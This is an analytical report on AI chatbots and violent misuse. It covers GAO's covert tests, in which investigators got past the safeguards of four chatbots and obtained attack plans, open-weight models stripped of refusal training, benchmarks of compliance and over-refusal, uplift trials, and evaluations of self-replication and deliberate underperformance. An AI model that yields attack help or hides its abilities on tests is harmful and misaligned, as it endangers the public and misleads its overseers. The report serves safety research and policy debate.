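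Refusals therefore work best against people who reveal what they want. Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, talked to ChatGPT about imagined mass shootings as well as about a faulty magazine. Her question about the magazine would have looked like a hobbyist's printing problem on its own, but the earlier conversations would have given a system strong grounds to refuse. To take earlier conversations into account, a company has to keep them and let software or staff examine them, and most of its users would be giving up privacy for someone else's safety.

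### Models that run outside the developer's control

A company can filter and monitor conversations, and suspend accounts, only on its own servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to suspend, and nobody else sees the conversation. The model's refusal training comes with the download, but people can remove it, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Tech Against Terrorism included two models with their refusal training removed in its benchmark. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them.

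Open-weight models aren't necessarily less safe than closed ones while their refusal training is intact. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Claude as the safest in the benchmark, and Tech Against Terrorism concludes that whether a model was open or closed explained little about its safety. The comparison is limited, though, because only four of the 27 models were closed.

Removing refusal training can make a model less capable, and the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than home computers have. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley treats size as a temporary obstacle, because a company in a permissive country could run an altered model and sell access to it. He considers open models valuable and doesn't want to ban them. He wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release and publish the results, which he believes no major developer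 of open-weight models has done. He also wants companies that host models to vet customers who run altered ones on a large scale.

Under a voluntary programme that began with an executive order in June 2026, US officials could test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials told companies that the testing would not include open-weight models, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Yet testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair them afterwards.

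### Which attacks the thresholds cover

Developers reserve their most demanding tests and protections for models that cross capability thresholds, which they define by the potential for very large disasters. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves, with a focus on harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, high-yield explosives, hacking and rogue AI, and neglect terrorists' use of their products.

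A knife attack or a single car bomb falls far below the scale of harm that OpenAI specifies. Companies still forbid help with such attacks in their ordinary rules for users. Google, for example, prohibits outputs enabling dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm. But these rules don't by themselves commit a company to a particular test before release, and a model could often give prohibited help without crossing a threshold.

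The companies' priorities are defensible. An engineered pathogen could kill more people than all of Europe's recent terrorist attacks combined, and strict filters on pathogens burden innocent users very little. The counterargument is that attacks with everyday goods happen every year, whereas nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic. Hadley accepts that work on catastrophic risks is legitimate but objects that it gets most of the money and attention.

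American state laws also concentrate on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". To count, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and it must also involve one of the following:

- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
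- A model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would therefore not cover a man who killed 60 people with a lorry or a conventional bomb after taking a chatbot's advice, because he chose and carried out the attack himself, though it could cover an AI system that did the same on its own initiative. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which reflects the sceptics' main argument. New York's legislators modelled the final version of their RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely on California's law, so it probably has the same gap.

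Federal testing has similar limits. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, the government's agreements with the main AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Some terrorist plots would fall under these headings, but most attacks Europol records would not.

### GAO's covert test

Auditors have done the official testing of AI help with conventional attacks. On 18 November 2026, GAO released the results of covert tests (GAO-27-108814) it ran that spring at Senator Maggie Hassan's request. Investigators posed as ordinary users without the companies' knowledge. GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the most widely used platforms, based on survey and web-traffic data. For its test scenarios, it randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Homeland Security News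 Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test once on each platform. They triggered safeguards on all four platforms and got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. In less than 12 hours per platform, they obtained information that GAO judged could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two platforms suggested a vehicle bomb, one suggested a drone attack on the grid, and one suggested an attack on the grid with firearms. FedScoop reports two drone attacks, but GAO's table lists one. All four platforms suggested a location, and three suggested a time.

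#### How GAO checked the answers

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that a bomb squad commander looked at the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. For safety, GAO modified some of its checks and left some instructions untested. It judged the plans "largely viable" on the basis of these checks, without carrying them out. GAO said it assessed whether the information could help with planning and did not predict whether an attack would succeed.

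Press accounts of the errors differ. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions a proposed date that didn't match a scheduled event, inaccurate maps, and overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some minor problems but that the two bombing plans were "free of hallucinations". Both accounts can be right only if Walsh meant the instructions for the device, because only the bombing plans contained exact dates. An attacker could easily discover a wrong date, but a beginner with no expert to ask, such as a bomb squad commander, would find a mistake in the technical instructions much harder to spot.

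GAO withheld its prompts, its methods for getting past safeguards, the details of the plans, and which platform produced which result. It had good reasons, but this means outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how much skill it took. Even the companies may struggle to learn from it. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

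One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, and two companies removed parts of the chat histories, although GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or faults. An attacker who had already copied the answers would have lost little. A late suspension can still help if a person reviews the account and warns someone who can act.

#### The companies' objections

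The four companies sent GAO written replies, and between them they raised most of the objections that a sceptical researcher would.

| Objection | Raised by | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials for statistics, and no fair comparison between platforms | Anthropic | Agreed |
| No comparison with people who had only internet search | Anthropic | Useful, but outside the scope |
| Unclear which details came from ChatGPT and which from investigators | OpenAI | Pointed to its account of its methods, and said ChatGPT did supply usable information |
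| Companies have improved their models and safeguards since | All four | Agreed that the tests captured one point in time |

One success is enough to support GAO's main finding that safeguards can fail, and its investigators succeeded in all four attempts. This suggests that skilled investigators succeed often, but four attempts are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If the investigators' true success rate were only one in two, they would still succeed four times out of four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The result indicates even less about unskilled users.

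The missing comparison with internet search is a bigger problem for GAO's statement that AI did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. The work did take hours with AI, but the weeks or months are an estimate, because GAO didn't give a second team the same task without AI. Nobody knows how long professional investigators would have needed with a search engine. IBTimes UK reports that GAO, replying to Anthropic, said measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope.

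OpenAI's objection about who supplied the details matters for the same reason. If GAO's investigators supplied the difficult parts from outside sources or their own experience, a beginner would get less from ChatGPT than the test suggests. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and, according to FedScoop, said that three fell short of its policies. If those three contained the dangerous material, a failure rate below 1% was enough to produce a plan. If they didn't, the investigators built much of the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. The second problem would be harder to fix, because a company would have to withhold ordinary answers or recognise the plan across a series of them.

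In the video interview that FedScoop reported, Walsh gave a similar breakdown from an unnamed company. About a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were benign answers, a third were refusals, and a third redirected the user to something less harmful. He joked that the company was almost showing off its safeguards, but added that GAO still "got the nefarious information that we were after".

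OpenAI also ran the requests behind the 325 responses through its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. It refused the requests that had led to the three failures. GAO's report didn't verify OpenAI's comparison. The comparison also used a fixed list of requests, while a real attacker reacts to each refusal and tries something else. To find out whether the new safeguards are better, investigators would have to test the new model from scratch.

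SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, moderates different accounts differently, and said that the paid American accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. Paid accounts are probably easier to trace, but many attackers in the United States could afford one.

### Two tests of willingness

GAO's investigators worked hard to get past safeguards. In two other tests of chatbots, the user made less effort, and in one of them the user revealed a lot.

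| | GAO | CCDH and CNN | Tech Against Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2026 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Systems tested | 4 chatbots | 10 chatbots | 27 models |
| User's apparent identity or purpose | Ordinary user | 13-year-old boy who showed signs of violent intent | Harmful, unstated or innocent purpose |
| Format | Under 12 hours per platform | 18 scenarios | One question, one answer |
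| Result | Usable attack information from all 4 | 8 of 10 helped in more than half of responses | About a third of responses gave usable help |

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, working with the broadcaster CNN. In November and December 2025, researchers created accounts for supposed 13-year-old boys and simulated people planning school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. Their prompts included clues such as racist remarks and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture hostile to women.

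ASIS International reports that, among the chatbots tested, Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. This large gap suggests that the companies with weaker safeguards could have done better with existing technology.

CCDH's figures depend on what it counted as help. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-funded programme, the chatbots' assistance included where to buy weapons near a particular place, which weapons are best for mass harm, and maps of schools and political offices. Most people could find a map of a school without a chatbot, so the study shows much more about the chatbots' willingness to help than about uplift. The scoring seems to have been careful. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations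 Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by dpsorg, a group building its own benchmark, credits CCDH with extensive expert validation and human annotation.

Even if none of the answers added much, the result is hard to excuse, because users who claimed to be children had given the chatbots exactly the kind of context that OpenAI's rule tells a model to use. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sold a knife to a boy in the same circumstances couldn't defend the sale by saying that other shops sell knives too.

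#### What a refusal rate leaves out

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure both whether models complied and how much their answers helped. Its graders separated refusals from compliance and compared the answers with automated web searches. The press release mentions almost 2,500 prompts, and Hadley's article mentions nearly 2,500 graded responses. Both figures probably count the same exchanges, which would mean about 90 questions for each of the 27 models.

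Models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they refused or warned about the danger but then supplied the content anyway, which Tech Against Terrorism calls *hedged compliance*. A grader who read only the opening lines would have counted these as refusals and reported a 72% refusal rate.

The results also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security (keeping a plot secret) and about planning and operations that involve AI agents. Hadley attributes this variation to developers building safeguards around the questions they expected.

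The low refusal rate for edged weapons should be read differently from the one for chemical weapons. Someone planning a stabbing needs almost no technical advice, so an answer about knives may be distasteful but add little capability. Improvised chemical weapons take skill and materials, so a good answer about them could help an attacker far more. The figures for each topic are also rough. If Tech Against Terrorism divided its questions evenly among the 26 kinds of misuse it tested, each figure rests on fewer than 100 responses from all the models combined.

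Tech Against Terrorism warns that a refusal rate isn't a safety rating. A model that refuses 95 of 100 requests but gives accurate, detailed instructions for the other five is more dangerous than one that refuses only 60 and answers the other 40 with generalities anyone could find in a newspaper. At least 15 of the 27 models it tested gave one or more answers about explosives or unconventional weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave answers that the graders considered both accurate and usable.

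Every request in the benchmark was harmful, so it also doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every question about chemicals, drones and knives would get a perfect refusal rate but fail gardeners and cooks with ordinary questions. Testers could correct this by adding innocent questions that resemble the harmful ones, then reporting both how often a model answers harmful questions and how often it refuses innocent ones. Without the second rate, a company could improve its result by making its model refuse more questions of both kinds.

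### Telling the police

Suspending an account ends a conversation, but the person can start another with a different account. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and she then used a second. Staff had flagged her use of ChatGPT internally, according to CCDH's summary of its report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. OpenAI saw no sign of an imminent attack and didn't tell the police. A news story carried by LexisNexis (2026) reports that the family of a girl gravely injured in the shooting is suing the company over that decision.

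People who want companies to report more argue that reporting should not depend on whether an attack is imminent. Many lone attackers reveal their plans months in advance, and by the time an attack is imminent, the attacker may no longer be asking questions. Shops in the EU must report suspicious chemical purchases whether or not an attack seems close. An AI company may know much more than a shop, since it can have weeks of conversation about what the person feels, wants and owns, and the person may have told nobody else. Hassan has called for companies to report illegal activity to the police.

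Reporting chatbot users to the police raises a privacy objection. People tell chatbots about anger, fantasies and fears that they might otherwise tell only a doctor, and most of them will never hurt anyone. If they expect a police visit, some will stop talking about violent thoughts, even to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help. Others will move to an open-weight model, where no company can see the conversation. A shop that reports a purchase is reporting something a person did, but an AI company would often be reporting only words, some of them written by novelists or by teenagers trying to be shocking.

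The other objection is that almost everyone a company flagged would be harmless. The same is true of suspicious purchases, but a mistake could do more damage here. Sending armed officers to the home of a teenager in a mental-health crisis can make the crisis much worse. AI companies also have customers in countries where the police would want to know who has been asking about protests.

In many US states, therapists may or must break confidentiality when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, even if no attack is imminent. An AI company could adopt a comparable rule for reporting users, with a trained person reviewing each case before anyone contacts the police. The reviewer would still know the user only through text, unlike a therapist, who can ask to see the patient again.

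It is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar without knowing how many other users had conversations like hers. Everyone now knows which banned user became a killer, but at the time her conversations may have stood out clearly, or they may have looked like those of thousands of people who did nothing. The police could have looked into every case if OpenAI closed ten accounts like hers that month, but ten thousand would have required a stricter rule for reporting, which might have missed her. Companies could make such decisions easier to assess by publishing how many accounts they close over threats of violence and how many they refer to the police, and the police could publish what they found when they looked into those referrals.

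## Measuring whether advice becomes physical capability

Blocking a chatbot's answer prevents harm only if someone could have used it. GAO, CCDH and Tech Against Terrorism tested what chatbots would tell a would-be attacker, but none had beginners try to use the answers. Researchers have started to run such experiments on harmless tasks, mostly in biology laboratories and with small robots.

### A ladder of evidence

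Tests of AI and physical skill can be roughly ordered from those that measure words to those that measure actions. People often quote results from tests that mostly measure words as though they came from tests closer to action.

| What a test finds | What that proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | The safeguards let the request through | Whether the answer is right |
| Experts judge the answer sound | A competent person could act on it | Whether a beginner could, and whether a search would have done as well |
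| People with AI outperform people with search on paper | AI improves what people can plan or explain | Whether they could carry out the plan |
| People with AI outperform people with search at physical work | AI improves what people can do | Whether the gain carries over to a dangerous task done in secret |
| A machine does the work unaided | Nobody nearby needs the skill | Who set it up, and whether it works outside the test |

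AI models can outperform human experts on written troubleshooting questions. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model from early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialities. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best systems scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written questions about experiments that had gone wrong.

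Beginners get only part of a model's ability when they use it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on 322 difficult virology questions. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have had older models, which would explain part of the gap, but novices also struggle to spot wrong answers.

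Novices still do much better with AI than without it on tasks that require no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although the two groups scored about the same on one test, of long-form virology work. The UK AI Security Institute found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure were 4.7 times higher for non-experts who used AI than for those who had only the internet. With that ratio, the AI group's success rate would be about 34% if the internet group's were 10%, and about 76% if it were 40%.

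### The nearest controlled trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised controlled trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Chance decided who got the AI, so the groups should otherwise have been alike. The trial tested laboratory biology, so its results apply to drones, printers and garden chemicals only to the extent that the skills are similar, which nobody has measured.

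The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. Seventy-six could use search engines, textbooks, videos and forums, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

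Participants worked on five tasks, and the main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

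Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The participants' records suggest why the AI didn't help more. It gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, so the AI group ordered supplies sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube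 as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

#### What the trial could have missed

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for high power by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference between the groups.

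By the usual approximation for the statistical test the researchers used, a trial with about 76 people per group and a 6.6% baseline would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the success rate rose to roughly 22%. The researchers' own estimate is somewhat more favourable. They put the chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would mean a rise to about 17%, at 73%. By either estimate, the trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had doubled the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 280 people per group.

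After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate loss, no effect and a large gain. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned before seeing the data.

Such gains probably do not multiply across a sequence of tasks. If success on each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely, completing all three would become almost three times as likely. The direct comparison for the core sequence had a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, which makes a gain that large unlikely. A probable reason is that the same capable people tend to pass every task, with or without help.

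The trial is therefore good evidence against the claim that the AI of mid-2025 could turn a large share of novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that AI added nothing. It may also be weaker evidence about simpler work. Adapting a household object is probably more like growing cells, which about half the participants managed with search alone, than like assembling DNA. If so, more people would succeed with AI's help, but many of them would have succeeded without it.

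A large gain in skill may not increase danger equally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This judgement is about pathogens and can't simply be applied to kitchen chemicals, but it makes sense that other obstacles would remain.

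#### British findings and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute sounds more worried about novices. It writes that in its internal studies, novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked AI, so its finding is compatible with the American trial, in which a few people with AI and a few without it succeeded at hard tasks.

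The link between use and success may simply reflect persistence. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in their cell-growing task and found none. The institute says it aims to publish more of its laboratory results, which could settle whether the two sets of findings really differ.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) describes a study that compared using a model awaiting release with using the internet. The study's organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts, spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Dividing the teams among four kinds of weapon and three experimental conditions leaves an average of about 44 per group, which can be too few for studying rare skills.

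### Harmless tests with robots

Some experiments have used hardware closer to everyday goods. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, where online advice is plentiful but sometimes wrong. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The Claude team sent its robot towards the other team's table because somebody had forgotten to check the distance, but an organiser caught it in time.

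The experiment compared only two teams on one day, so its result is little more than anecdotal. The baseline is also odd, because all eight people used Claude every day at work and half of them suddenly had to work without it. Anthropic accepts that the gap between the teams would probably be narrower among people less used to AI. However, the organisers gave the struggling team a hint, which made the gap look smaller than it was. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude, though it was open about these problems.

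The follow-up is more striking. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempt most of the same tasks without a human team. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude, August 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

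The last figure is an average of three trials. The newer model worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the commands. When Anthropic tried the older model by itself in 2025, it couldn't connect to the robot. In less than a year, the software went from helping people with these parts of the job to doing them with little human help.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards home, but it couldn't keep correcting the ball's path, which people using a hand controller learned to do with a little practice. The tasks it excelled at mainly involved writing code, where a mistake produces an error message and wastes a few seconds.

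In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs (2025) tested language models on household errands by having each one control a small wheeled robot. The robot had to find a delivery, identify the package likely to contain butter, and take it to someone. The best model completed 40% of the attempts, compared with 95% for people who steered the same robot remotely. No model ever detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved.

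These scores are rough. Each model had five tries at each of six tasks, so 40% is 12 successes out of 30, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The human score comes from only three operators. The models date from 2025, and scores for their successors don't appear to be public. Project Fetch gives reason to doubt that the gap is still as wide.

Progress with robot arms and hands is equally hard to summarise. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of 15 everyday challenges expected them to remain unsolved for years, but one company's robot completed 11 within months, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that most demonstrations use robots tuned for one task in one place. Success in such a demonstration is little evidence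 of how a robot would perform if it had to improvise. Epoch AI also finds that robots become less reliable in homes and typically work three to ten times more slowly than people.

Claims that a machine worked unaided also need checking. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the materials just when results jumped. The laboratory was also full of expensive automated equipment. A test relevant to everyday goods would measure what a machine can do with cheap hardware in a place nobody has prepared for it.

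### A safe test for everyday goods

No public trial like Hong and colleagues' has used the tools and materials that ordinary people buy. Researchers could run one safely with a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. For example, beginners could design, print and assemble a small plastic gearbox that lifts a bag of sugar, then repair a second gearbox in which the researchers had planted a fault. The work requires planning, measuring, adapting a design and finding out why something has failed.

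The trial would compare at least two groups of novices, one with ordinary search and the other with search and AI. A third group with a human instructor would make the result much easier to interpret. If 40% succeeded with search alone, 60% with search and AI, and 80% with an instructor, AI would have raised the success rate half as much as an instructor did.

The researchers should first try the task on a few dozen people and adjust its difficulty. If about 40% of the search group is expected to succeed, 76 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 61%, or one and a half times the baseline. The biology trial needed more than a threefold rise. Timing each stage would also capture the progress that many people make without finishing.

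Whoever scores the gearboxes shouldn't know which group made them. In the biology trial, participants handed in samples under code names, and couriers mixed the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. Before they start, the researchers should also publish their main measure, statistical test and the size of difference that would matter. Otherwise they could search the data for whichever comparison came out best.

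Trial plans sometimes have to change. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus, and replaced their planned statistical test because there were too few successes for it to work properly. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour either group.

To test substitution, the researchers could take away a material that everybody was relying on halfway through and measure how long each group needed to find another way to lift the sugar. If people with AI recovered in an hour and the others took a day, that would be direct evidence that AI weakens restrictions on particular goods. If both groups took a day, the argument that AI creates general-purpose adversaries would look weaker, at least for beginners. No published trial seems to have tried this, though it would cost very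 little extra.

#### What it would leave out

Success with a gearbox wouldn't show that the same person could build a weapon. Experts would have to judge how similar the skills are, and they might disagree. Testing several unrelated tasks would give better evidence than testing one, because AI might help a lot with gears but very little with wiring. Participants would also be paid volunteers working in good conditions, with the materials provided and no reason to fear the police. An attacker has to get the materials, work in secret and be willing to hurt people, so a trial that leaves out those obstacles can't estimate how many attacks AI would cause.

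A trial could also underestimate AI's effect. Some participants barely use the AI, while a determined attacker might spend months learning to get good answers from it. A researcher who helped run the biology trial and wrote METR's account of it says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in real life.

A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to maintain. The biology trial had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and soon few people will search without AI. The proper comparison for a new model may therefore soon be last year's model. Each model could then show only a small uplift over the one before, even as the total gain since 2022 became very large. A search-only group is worth keeping to measure that total, even after searching without AI has become artificial.

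An ethics committee should approve the design, as one did for the biology trial. Participants should know the study's purpose and shouldn't leave with a dangerous skill. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and five unconnected tasks, so nobody who completed them all had practised making a dangerous virus from start to finish. An advisory board that included biosecurity experts considered the risks of publishing and approved the paper.

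Studies of harmless tasks are easier to publish. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests, as GAO did with its prompts, so outsiders have to take much of the work on trust. Researchers could publish everything about the gearbox task, including the data. They could show only a small group of cleared reviewers any analysis of which dangerous skills the task most resembles and whether a particular model is unusually helpful with those skills.

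Results also go out of date quickly. Four leading models came out while the biology trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year full-time. The METR researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker written tests predict what people can do. The researcher considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since most costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward.

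A delay of a few months may be tolerable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a danger. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before release, when the developer is least likely to want to wait.

### Which claims can anyone test?

Whether a threat model is speculative depends on which part of it someone is asking about.

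| Claim | When researchers could test it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots answer harmful requests and refuse innocent ones | Now | Matched sets of questions |
| Language models accept harmful instructions for robots | Now | Simulations and supervised laboratory robots |
| AI helps beginners make and repair ordinary things | Now | The trial outlined above |
| AI helps beginners make something dangerous | By proxy | The same trial, with expert judgement of how alike the skills are |
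| AI helps attackers get round a restriction | By proxy | Removing a material halfway through |
| AI encouragement keeps people committed to violence | By proxy, but poorly | Persistence at a dull, harmless task |
| An AI system can obtain money and help without permission | By proxy | Simulated banks, shops and hiring sites |
| An AI system would organise physical violence unasked and succeed | Not before the capability exists | Tests of separate parts only |

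Most of the debate over chatbots that advise people concerns the first six rows of the table. It has lasted for years largely because hardly anyone has run the tests.

The idea of an AI system that attacks on its own initiative is more speculative, but parts of it can be tested. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet, which includes passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, and the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power. The tasks are simplified versions of what a system would face outside the test, so the scores are more reliable evidence of a trend than of present ability.

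A system that passed every separate test might still be unable to combine the tasks, keep going for weeks and avoid notice. Failure is reassuring only if the system was trying to pass. The institute found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform on a test when instructed to, although it hasn't caught one doing so unprompted. This problem doesn't arise when testing a novice on a gearbox, and it would get worse as systems became more capable.

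### What to do about claims that nobody can test yet

One view is that money should go into measuring what AI systems can do, and that governments should restrict nothing until a test finds a danger. On this view, a danger that no present observation could disprove can justify any rule, and the rule would immediately burden hobbyists, small shops and researchers. Informed people also make wrong predictions. The experts and forecasters who considered the biology trial expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, about five times the actual rate. A law based on such a guess might protect against a machine that never appears, or regulate the wrong part of it. For example, legislators worried about armed robots could spend years on robot standards when the real problem was payments.

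The other answer is that evidence may come too late to be useful. Laws on chemicals and printers take years to start working, while in Project Fetch less than a year separated a model that couldn't connect to a robot from one that connected in minutes. For a system acting alone, the first convincing proof might be an attack. The next forecasting error could also easily be in the other direction. People can hold this view even if they think an autonomous attack is unlikely, provided they think the harm could be severe and some precautions would be a small burden by comparison.

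The two sides disagree less about preparation than about restriction. The METR researcher distinguishes when to develop a safeguard from when it must work reliably, and argues that companies should start developing before a trial shows the need. A government could similarly draft rules for AI systems that buy goods and hire people, and state in advance which test result would bring the rules into force. One trigger might be a system that, in a sealed simulation, obtains money it has no right to and uses it to hire someone for a harmful job. This approach would make the rules depend on evidence, as those who want to wait prefer, and spare those who want to act years of drafting after the evidence arrived. The two sides would still have to agree on how demanding the test should be and whether developers may release open-weight models before anyone has run it.
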